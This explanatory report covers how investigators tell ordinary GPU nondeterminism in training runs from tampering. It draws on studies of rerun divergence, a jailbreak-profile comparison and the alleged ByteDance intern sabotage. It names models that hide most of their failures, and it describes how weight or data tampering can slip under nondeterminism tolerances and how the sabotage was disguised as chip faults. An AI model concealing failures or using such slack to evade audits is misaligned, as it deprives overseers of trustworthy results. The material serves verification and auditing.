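# Telling ordinary training nondeterminism from tampering: bit-identical and behavioural comparison of training runs

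## What it means for two training runs to match

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training run sets these weights by starting from initial values, usually random, and repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the program runs the network on a batch of training examples and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that falls as the outputs improve. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and an optimizer moves the weights slightly in those directions. Most optimizers keep running averages of earlier gradients, so their steps depend on the run's history as well as the current batch.

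Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, to order the data and sometimes inside the network. A generator computes them from a starting value called the seed, and the same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. The declared data, code, settings and seeds make up the run's recipe. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which training can resume. A complete checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the resumed run drifts away from the original even if nobody has tampered with it.

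Running the same training recipe twice usually produces models with different weights. This is a nuisance for researchers and a real problem for an investigator, such as a customer checking that a cloud company trained the model as agreed, or a laboratory that suspects an insider. An investigator who reruns the recipe and gets different weights has to work out whether the difference comes from tampering or ordinary nondeterminism.

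### Why honest runs differ

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a trained model: the code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain down to compiler versions, and the hardware down to the chip's design and driver. A recipe that declares only code, data, settings and seeds leaves the rest unspecified. The rest matters because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

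Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a three-number example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest finite value is 65504. Near that value, neighbouring FP16 numbers lie 32 apart. So:

$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

$$65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 65504 + (-65504) = 0$$

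On the second line, the inner sum should be −65503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so the machine rounds it back to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the answer. Training consists largely of long sums, so anything that changes their order can change the weights.

A GPU, the type of chip that does most training, divides a sum among many cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), the order of addition can vary between runs. Most kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, combine their partial sums in a preset order instead, so parallelism alone does not make results vary. A test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU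 a thousand times and got the same bits every time. The important exception in language-model training is attention, the operation that relates each word fragment (token) in a text to the others. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation to the backward pass, the half of the computation that produces gradients, where many processors update one gradient through atomic adds. Forcing a set order there removes the variation but can cut that pass's throughput by up to 37.9%.

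Rounding can differ even when the order of operations is the same. To compute $a \times b + c$, a chip may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it may use a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once. NVIDIA gives an example using decimals with four digits after the point. For $x = 1.0008$, the exact value of $x^2 - 1$ is $1.60064 \times 10^{-3}$. The fused operation gives $1.6006 \times 10^{-3}$, while the two-step version first rounds $x^2$ to 1.0016 and gives $1.6000 \times 10^{-3}$. Both answers comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and the compiler often determines which method is used.

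Different chips can also return different results for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two four-element vectors on two NVIDIA GPU models. The A100 returned 0.0020, which is correct to the digits shown, and the L40S returned 0. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same random numbers either. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from one seed, and that even on a single NVIDIA GPU, the way the program divides the work affects which random number goes to which position. The paper's remedy is a generator that computes the value at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, without keeping any state between draws.

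The choice of kernel can also change the result. Software libraries often hold several kernels for the same operation and time them to find the fastest. The documentation of OpenXLA, a compiler for machine learning, lists the chip's temperature and clock speed among the factors that can change which kernel is fastest, so compiling one program twice can produce two programs that sum in different orders. A software update can have the same effect even when the code is unchanged. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes how the driver sometimes assembles the final machine code when a program loads, in which case a new driver can change the bits of the result.

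Batch size can also change a model's output. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 language model for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the most probable token, and got 80 distinct texts. All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Servers generally group incoming requests into batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The laboratory wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each item's terms in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. In a separate speed test, the new kernels took 42 seconds after some tuning, up from 26. These experiments concern running a model, but reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has just generated,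 so differences in generation change the training data. Developers have taken up the idea quickly. *Detent* (2026) lists batch-invariant modes in the serving programs SGLang and vLLM, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek made the whole training stack of its V4 model batch-invariant and deterministic.

Finally, changing the number of GPUs can change the result, because splitting a model across more chips splits its sums in more places. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of two, with all else the same, and the loss curve changed. Repeating the two-GPU run reproduced it bit for bit. The size of the effect depends on the number format. Moving from two GPUs to four altered 18 times as many output tokens with 4-bit MXFP4 as with 16-bit BF16. Donaghy and colleagues point out that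 conventional data loaders also deal out different batches when the number of workers changes, so the two runs no longer see the same examples at the same steps.

Differences in the last digit matter because they often grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, an effect that fades rapidly as training goes on. Reinforcement learning can also amplify differences late in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles and kept the seed, the data order and the total batch fixed. They changed only how the program split each batch, which would not affect the result in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of splitting the batch, the share of failed attempts in which the model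 admitted failure ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while its success rate stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. When they repeated one configuration five times, all five runs matched bit for bit.

### What a deterministic mode covers

That last result shows that honest runs can match, given enough control. Most training software has a "deterministic mode" for this purpose, but "deterministic" here means only that a computation gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software. The usual modes do not provide reproducibility across hardware, a stronger property that requires the same bits on different kinds of processor.

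PyTorch is the most widely used training framework, and its *Reproducibility* (2026) guidance does not guarantee complete reproducibility across releases, individual code commits or platforms, or between a CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, written for its TAO training toolkit, tells users to expect identical results only when runs use the same GPU architecture, library versions and GPU count. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* also requires the same parallelism layout, meaning how the program divides the model and data among chips.

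Even within those limits, deterministic settings can fail to make runs repeatable. When an operation has no deterministic version, PyTorch's mode can either stop with an error or print a warning and use the nondeterministic version. TAO uses the warning setting, so a run with determinism switched on may still vary. AMD found that its switches did not affect the custom kernels of DeepSeek-V4, two groups of which broke repeatability in the backward pass. The configuration that did repeat uses so much memory that AMD calls it a correctness harness and not a training recipe. AMD's check compared printed loss values between two runs, which is weaker than comparing the weights. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of language-model memory use, a rerun in the same process matched at only 30% of positions, and PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The researchers traced the mismatch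 to one attention backend, whose forward pass PyTorch's guidance lists as deterministic. With that backend switched off, every position matched, across processes and machines. An investigator who trusted the deterministic setting might have suspected tampering.

Stronger guarantees exist for individual operations. One of NVIDIA's libraries offers three levels of reproducibility for sums: no guarantee, the same result on every run on one GPU, and the same result on different GPUs. The strictest level sorts numbers into preset ranges of magnitude before adding them and takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems. It covers only sums, so it cannot by itself make a whole training run reproducible on different GPUs.

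An investigator has to establish case by case whether a given run used deterministic methods. AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but advises against it in production. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

### Three claims about a match

People say that two runs "match" when they mean one of three quite different things.

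Two runs are bit-identical when their results are equal in every stored bit. The convenient way to test this is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single bit gives an unrelated fingerprint, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. To get a matching hash from a rerun, the investigator needs the full recipe, arithmetic that repeats exactly, and, if the rerun starts midway, complete checkpoints. A match confirms that the declared inputs produce the published weights, which is the use Hatta has in mind. However, the test fails in the same way whether the runs differ in one last digit or used entirely different data. Two runs can also match when both are compromised, for example because the declared dataset contains poisoned documents or both runs used the same doctored library.

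Two runs agree within a tolerance when the distance between them is below a threshold set from the differences seen between honest executions. If $w$ and $w'$ are the two lists of weights, the test might be $\lVert w - w' \rVert < \tau$. Setting $\tau$ requires several honest executions, preferably on all the kinds of hardware that the recipe allows. The test misses any change that keeps the distance below $\tau$. Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could use the slack left by nondeterminism to hide harmful changes. Similarly, Rhyner and colleagues point out that the tolerances commonly used in software testing could accept many incorrect kernels.

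Two models are behaviourally equivalent when they differ by no more than a stated margin on a stated set of inputs and measures. Testing for this requires no access to the training process, but it does require careful measurement. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version used for an evaluation can change a model's responses significantly, so the same model may get different results in two evaluations. The claim of equivalence also covers only what was tested. An investigator who compared only success rates in the experiment by Feng and colleagues could have judged the runs to be similar and missed that one model admitted most of its failures while another hid most of them. Tests can also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

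Bit-identity implies the other two claims. The distance between identical weights is zero, and identical weights behave identically in the same evaluation setup. Neither of those two claims implies bit-identity, and neither implies the other. An attacker can choose a small change to the weights that alters behaviour far more than rounding noise of the same size. Renumbering a network's internal units leaves its function unchanged but puts its list of weights far from the original, which is why Kwok and colleagues also measured distances after lining up the units of the two networks.

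### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose the runs fail to match. The investigator has four hypotheses to weigh.

- Ordinary nondeterminism: everyone followed the recipe, and the arithmetic, scheduling or hardware it allowed left room for variation.
- An undeclared change of setup: somebody updated a driver or restarted the job on more GPUs, meant nothing by it and kept no record.
- A fault: a chip or a program computed something wrongly.
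- Tampering: somebody deliberately altered the data, code, settings, weights or records and did not declare it.

Whether a difference between two runs counts as ordinary nondeterminism or an undeclared change depends on what the recipe fixed. Moving a job from an A100 to an L40S is ordinary if the recipe allows any GPU, but it is an undeclared change if the recipe specifies the A100.

What a mismatch says about these hypotheses depends on how often honest runs mismatch, and Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observed mismatch $M$,

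$$P(H \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(M \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

where the sum runs over all four hypotheses. Take some invented numbers. Before looking, the investigator gives ordinary nondeterminism a probability of 90%, an undeclared change 7%, a fault 2% and tampering 1%. Assume that a change, a fault or tampering always alters the final bits. In a loosely controlled setup, honest reruns differ 99% of the time. In a tightly controlled one they differ once in a thousand.

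| Hypothesis | Before the comparison | After a mismatch, loose setup | After a mismatch, tight setup | Tight setup, and the logs show no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nondeterminism | 90% | 89.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Undeclared change of setup | 7% | 7.1% | 69.4% | 11.2% |
| Fault | 2% | 2.0% | 19.8% | 57.5% |
| Tampering | 1% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 28.7% |

In the loose setup, the mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering, whose probability rises from 1% to about 1.01%. In the tight setup, it is strong evidence that something changed, since the probability that ordinary nondeterminism is the cause falls from 90% to under 1%. The probability of tampering rises about tenfold, but only to about 10%. The odds among an undeclared change, a fault and tampering stay at 7 to 2 to 1 because a mismatch is equally likely under all three, so a more precise comparison cannot separate them.

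The last column adds a check of the machine logs, which show the declared versions and hardware throughout. The assumed probability of such a clean log is 5% after an undeclared change and 90% under each of the other hypotheses, including tampering, because a competent saboteur would leave the logs looking normal. With this evidence, the probability of an undeclared change drops to 11%, a fault becomes the leading explanation, and the probability of tampering rises to 29%. That is ample reason to test the chips and keep investigating, but far from enough to accuse anyone.

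The same reasoning applies to cruder signs of trouble, such as a loss that shoots up and never recovers. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their seed. Two diverged and two stayed stable. When the researchers trained on their clean corpus, none of the 20 seeds at each model size diverged. A diverged run would therefore be a good reason to investigate in the clean-corpus setting, but unremarkable in the first.

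The answer therefore depends on how often honest runs fail to match, which is hard to establish. The five matching repeats by Feng and colleagues are encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a true mismatch rate as high as 45%. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand by repetition alone would take about 3,000 runs without a single mismatch, which nobody will do with a large model. An investigator who wants to rely on a rate that low needs an argument based on how the arithmetic in training works. If only an ordinary training setup is available, the investigator needs measurements of how far apart honest runs end up.

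## How much honest reruns differ: language models pretrained twice from one seed

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining, which takes most of the computing, teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how alike two finished models are when they share a base model, only a corpus, or neither. They also pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, which is the experiment an investigator most needs.

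### What two models share

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 corpora (a corpus, with its filtering and mixing, is called a "data recipe" in the paper). Each run covers 100 billion tokens. The three runs on a corpus differ only in their seed, which sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers ran the same safety post-training on each of the 75 base models with two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models.

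They then gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap harmful requests in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, and a separate model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals. A model's profile is its share of non-refusals on each prompt, and the correlation between two profiles measures how much two models fail on the same prompts.

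Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate below 1. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's reliability $\rho$, which is how well its profile agrees with itself across two halves of its answers, and divided the raw correlation $r$ between models $a$ and $b$ accordingly:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \, \rho_b}}$$

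With reliabilities near 0.945, for example, a raw correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984.

Models built on the same pretraining run had an average corrected correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for models that shared only the corpus and 0.779 for models from different corpora. The order was the same on all 25 corpora. Changing the corpus as well as the run therefore had little further effect on which prompts worked, although the corpus did affect how often a model failed overall.

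As a judge, WildGuard overestimated non-refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, which an audit against human labels lowered to 0.278. But the main result also holds without WildGuard. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, the correlation between models with a common base was still higher than between models with only a common corpus, by 0.156 before correction (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

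### Pretraining again from the same seed

The 0.811 figure compares runs with different seeds, so it does not measure how much exact repeats of a recipe differ. To test that, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the released models twice more on their own H200 GPUs. All 99 blocks of initial weights matched the original's bit for bit, and the data order matched the order they had rebuilt from the seed. They could not match the original GPU type or the exact library versions, and they did not enable a deterministic mode.

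Three short runs of this kind separated quickly. After one step, between 93 and 96 of the 99 blocks already differed, by about 2.5 parts per million of the weights' overall size. By step 100 the gap was about 2%, and it was almost the same between runs on different machines as between runs on the same machine. The training log prints the loss and the overall size of the gradient to four digits. The logged gradient size first differed between step 4 and step 6, and the logged loss between step 7 and step 26, so an investigator with only the log would date the split too late.

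The two full reruns lasted 69,369 steps each. The table compares them with the original, using only models trained on that corpus. Weight distance here is the distance between two base models' weights divided by the length of the weight vector.

| What the two models share | Weight distance between base models | Corrected correlation on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0 | 0.985 |
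| The corpus and the pretraining seed | 1.32 to 1.34 | 0.844 |
| The corpus only | 1.42 | 0.814 |

Two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times their length apart, so unrelated weights would give a distance of 1.42. The reruns ended about 94% of that distance apart and had reached about 85% by step 2,500. In behaviour, they were only 18% of the way from models that share a corpus to models that share a run.

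This did not show in the loss. The reruns finished with held-out losses (losses on text kept out of training) of 2.6489 and 2.6522, compared with an average of 2.6551 for the three released runs. The typical spread between seeds was 0.0125.

A seed fixes both the initial weights and the data order, and two partial reruns separated them. One used the initial weights of the first released run and the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. The corrected correlation was 0.822 for models that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 for models that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

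A common seed was not enough because it fixes the initial weights and the training data, but not the rounding at each step. The rounding differences grew until little of the common start was left. Models post-trained from the same base model behave alike because they inherit its finished weights. The researchers tested this explanation by repeating only the post-training of twelve models, with the same seeds but the work divided differently among the GPUs. The results support it. The new models had a corrected correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones, and no model's refusal rate on any source of prompts changed by more than 2.23 percentage points.

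These results all come from two full reruns of one model, and the published intervals mostly reflect the choice of prompts, not the choice of runs. The small advantage of a common seed may be due to which runs the researchers happened to compare, since on harmless prompts the same-seed models agreed less (0.819) than models with different seeds (0.851).

Comparing behavioural profiles correctly matched a model to the other model from the same pretraining run, among all 75 runs, every time, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. An investigator who has a base model could therefore test a company's claim to have post-trained it, at least under similar post-training. The same comparison cannot show whether the base model was pretrained honestly, because an honest rerun would fail it too. A new weakness is not suspicious in itself either, because the most effective of 91 attack templates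 stayed the most effective in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same corpus, compared with 67% of pairs from one pretraining run.

### How small differences grow

Earlier experiments on image classifiers gave similar results. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained one network 50 times with fixed seeds and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They concluded that GPU nondeterminism accounts for about 74% of the spread, but this percentage assumes that the sources of variation add together.

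Training runs that differ only in randomness from the GPU library apparently diverge about as much as runs with different initial weights or data order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 small image classifiers for each of several sources of randomness. Two models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images whether they differed in initial weights, data order or only the low-level GPU library's randomness, and on 10.7% when everything varied at once. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows had about the same effect. In one such pair, accuracy after three passes through the data was 41.27% for one model and 30.85% for the other, yet both finished at about 90%, so a large gap partway through training can be harmless.

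Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, got a similar result without changing the initial weights. They multiplied each update by a number and divided it by the same number, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but can alter the last bit. Accuracy then varied about as much as it does across random seeds. Choosing a suitable learning rate, which controls the size of each step, removed the divergence.

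*The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok and colleagues, asked when in training a disturbance matters. The researchers trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and added a small perturbation to one copy. They then trained both copies deterministically on the same batches, so that any later difference came from the perturbation. At the end they compared the copies in four ways:

- the straight-line distance between their weights;
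- the loss barrier, explained below;
- the loss barrier after reordering one network's internal units to match the other's;
- the similarity of the networks' internal activations on the same inputs.

To find the loss barrier, the researchers mixed the two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, in every proportion $\alpha$ and measured the loss $\ell$ of each mixture. The barrier is the largest rise above the weighted average of the two original losses:

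$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\left[\,\ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\right]$$

A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks are in the same low-loss region, while a high barrier means that training has taken them to different solutions.

For image classifiers, changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a perturbation had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

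Networks that started from a pretrained model were orders of magnitude more stable, which fits the near-identical results Chang and colleagues got when they repeated post-training. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable when training continued on a new task. In those models, weight distance had little or no correlation with the loss barrier, so it was a poor guide to whether two models had reached different solutions.

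Small perturbations can change a language model's predictions even when they occur well after the first steps of pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied perturbations of nominal size $10^{-5}$ to a 77-million-parameter model at different points in a 5,000-step run. After a perturbation at step 2,000, 35.7% of the model's top next-token predictions had changed within 200 steps, and about 27% differed after 1,000 steps. When the perturbation came at step 4,000, only 1% to 1.5% differed after 1,000 steps. The average loss moved by at most 0.06 nats (the usual unit of loss), because many of the changed predictions were near-ties.

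Perturbing only the optimizer's running averages had as large an effect as perturbing the weights. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate at each checkpoint correlated at 0.984 with how far the updates later separated, which suggests that much of the sensitivity depends on step size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was less sensitive, with about 2.3% of its top predictions changing. A tolerance that suits one checkpoint may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

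A deliberate change can have a smaller effect than this noise. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models deterministically and replaced one row of text in one batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Matching hashes confirmed that each altered run and its unaltered twin were bit-identical until then. By the end of training, the altered run's weights were 44% as far from its twin's as those of a run with a different seed would be. The distance was almost the same whether the new text was prose or random characters, so it didn't indicate what the text contained. In Chang and colleagues' reruns, nondeterminism alone moved the weights 94% as far as a change of seed would. The models and corpora differ, so the comparison is rough, but noise would probably hide a one-row edit in a setup like theirs. With deterministic training, an investigator can detect the edit by comparing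 the weights.

### Testing a suspect run against honest ones

When training runs do not repeat exactly, a suspect run should be compared with the variation among honest runs. A single rerun is not enough to measure that variation, and the usual error bar on a test score reflects only the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an error bar of ±3.4 percentage points on a 1,000-question benchmark and finds roughly twice as much variation from training the model again.

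Guessing how much honest reruns will differ works badly. Before their large reruns, Chang and colleagues repeated a 150-million-parameter run and required its perplexity, a measure computed from the loss, to stay within 1% of the original's on eleven sets of text. They fell back on 1% because nobody had measured the real variation, and it proved too tight. The rerun differed from the original by up to 4.7%. They then trained the model again on their own hardware, and early in training the two reruns differed by as much as 15.6%.

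They had the same problem with post-training, where they based a loss tolerance on just one pair of honest runs. Two later runs used the same training settings but shared their GPUs, and both fell outside the tolerance. The researchers could not tell whether sharing the GPUs had affected training or the tolerance was too narrow.

With enough reruns, a simple rank test avoids guesswork. The investigator chooses one measure, such as the final held-out loss, and computes it for $n$ honest reruns and the suspect run. If the suspect run is honest too, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest value. With 20 reruns, the chance that the suspect run exceeds them all is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This is a one-sided p-value: the probability of a result at least this extreme in the chosen direction if nothing is wrong. When $b$ of the honest runs are at least as extreme as the suspect,

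$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the corresponding formula for tests that compare data with random rearrangements of the same data. The added 1 counts the suspect run. Without it, a suspect more extreme than all 20 reruns would get a p-value of zero, wrongly implying that 20 reruns can rule out an honest explanation. Phipson and Smyth warn against this mistake in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016).

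The test does not require a bell curve, but the honest reruns must vary in every way the recipe allowed the suspect run to vary, including hardware and software versions. If the measure is a distance from other runs, the investigator must compute it the same way for all 21 runs, each against the other 20. The investigator must also fix the measure and its direction in advance, because someone who tries ten independent measures has a 39% chance of finding at least one on which an honest suspect run comes out highest.

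Some honest runs are unusual. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. A small p-value, like any other mismatch, does not identify tampering as the cause.

With fewer reruns, the rank test soon loses its force: three can never give a p-value below 1/4. Chang and colleagues had only three released runs on their main corpus, so they borrowed the spread from all 25 corpora. They compared a new run's result $x$ with the average $\bar m$ of the three released runs by computing

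$$z = \frac{|x-\bar m|}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation between seeds. The extra third allows for the uncertainty in an average of only three runs. They accepted values up to 2, and their first full rerun scored 0.43 on held-out loss. This method is much cheaper than 20 reruns, but it relies on the spread being similar across corpora.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

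A suspect run that falls among the honest ones has not been shown to be equivalent to them, because the rank test may be too weak to detect the change. If the honest results follow a bell curve and tampering shifts the measure by one standard deviation, the suspect will exceed all 20 reruns only about 22% of the time. The test still misses a shift of two standard deviations in about 45% of cases.

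Speck and Shepard's experiment has the same limitation. Fifty steps after one of their inserted passages, the models predicted it about 0.04 nats better. At the end of training they found no significant difference, but for that passage their test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.025 nats or more, so a smaller effect could have remained.

To show equivalence, the investigator first chooses an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least $\delta$, rather than zero, and the data have to rule this out. The usual method, two one-sided tests, declares equivalence at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point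 quality scale, partly because 3 points is less than the typical disagreement between human raters.

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of language-model designs, five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. An investigator who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore largely choose the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes its margins from its own data, so it rightly claims only to have excluded effects larger than those margins, not to have shown equivalence.

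It also matters which sources of uncertainty the confidence interval includes. In Chang and colleagues' partial reruns, sharing the data order changed the correlation by −0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.006. That interval fits within a margin of 0.01, but it accounts only for the choice of prompts. When the researchers left out one base model at a time, the standard error was 0.040, which implies a 90% interval of roughly ±0.07. This is enough evidence to say that these particular models behave similarly, but far too little to say that the data order never matters.

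Similarly, an investigator with enough prompts can show that a suspect run's model is behaviourally equivalent to another model on a stated test. But the investigator has only one result from the suspect run's training process, so these prompts can't show that the process was honest.

Sometimes no useful margin exists. In the jailbreak study, a single model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.44 percentage points. A customer who cannot accept a change of more than 2 points would have to reject many honest reruns. A wider margin would let those reruns pass, but it would also let through changes the customer cannot accept.

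### The cost of a baseline

Each full rerun of the 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 H200 GPU-hours, so 20 reruns would take about 15,000. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each of those models took about 15,000 GPU-hours on the older A100, so 20 would take about 300,000.

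Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 10,000 times as much compute as Chang and colleagues' model. Twenty reruns would take around 150 million H200-hours, or about 20 months on 10,000 GPUs.

Researchers already limit repeat runs at much smaller scales. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained most of its 3-billion-parameter configurations only once and used three seeds for the most important comparison. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a study of optimizers, calls repeating every configuration across several seeds computationally impractical. It repeated eight smaller runs once each with the same seed and found final losses within 0.0029 of the originals. The losses matched closely, but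 the jailbreak study shows how much behaviour can change while the loss stays the same.

For a very large model, rerunning a short stretch of training from a complete checkpoint is more realistic than repeating the whole run, and it gives small differences less time to grow. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest remeasuring the variation between honest reruns at each checkpoint, because the same perturbation can fade at one checkpoint and spread through the model's predictions at another.

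## Sabotage and faulty chips: the ByteDance incident and silent data corruption

A training run that falls outside the range expected from ordinary nondeterminism may have suffered a chip fault or sabotage. Both can look like bad luck, with the loss jumping for no visible reason or the job repeatedly stopping. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had such problems in 2024, and the company later blamed an intern. Google and Meta have traced other training problems to chips that return wrong results without reporting an error.

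### What happened at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It said its commercial projects, online business and large models were unaffected, according to the translation in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*. Rumours had put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated", as Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024).

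That November the company sued him for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. It also demanded a public apology. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the court of first instance had ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but had rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending at that point. According to ifeng Tech's summary, Bloomberg's reporters saw the ruling and wrote that the intern also had to forfeit his wages. The court had not published the ruling by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which technical claims, if any, the judges had accepted.

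The technical claims come mostly from colleagues. Anonymous posts in 2024 alleged that the intern had attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. In October 2026, after he gave his own version in a podcast, former colleagues published a much longer account, which several of them signed by name. ifeng Tech looked up three of the signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the main project affected. 字母榜 (Zimubang, 2026), a Chinese technology publication, compared the three versions and found no court ruling on the colleagues' allegations.

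| | ByteDance | The intern | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to disrupt training | Used a program to stall or stop jobs | Altered seeds, optimizer and data-loading code, corrupted weights and killed processes |
| Whose work suffered | A research project | One other intern's experiments | An image-generation project, then a larger video-generation project |

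If the colleagues are right, much of the sabotage looked like ordinary training problems. They allege that the intern edited the training cluster's copy of PyTorch. One edit allegedly replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time in nanoseconds, so each process shuffled differently and no rerun could reproduce the order.

They also allege that he added random noise to the weights of a pretrained text model that the image project relied on, then rescaled them to their original overall size. The project's lead eventually solved the problem by downloading a fresh copy, but nobody found out at the time why that worked. Comparing hashes would have exposed such a change, but comparing the overall size of the weights would not.

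According to the colleagues, the video project at first stopped every day or two. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours, and spikes in the loss made its experiments useless. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the job around the clock. Z Finance (2026), which retells the colleagues' side, describes one machine in about a hundred that produced wild values but behaved normally when engineers tested it alone. An engineer would reasonably suspect a bad chip. Wu, writing for the news site TechNode in 2024, relayed a report that an internal team could not find the cause.

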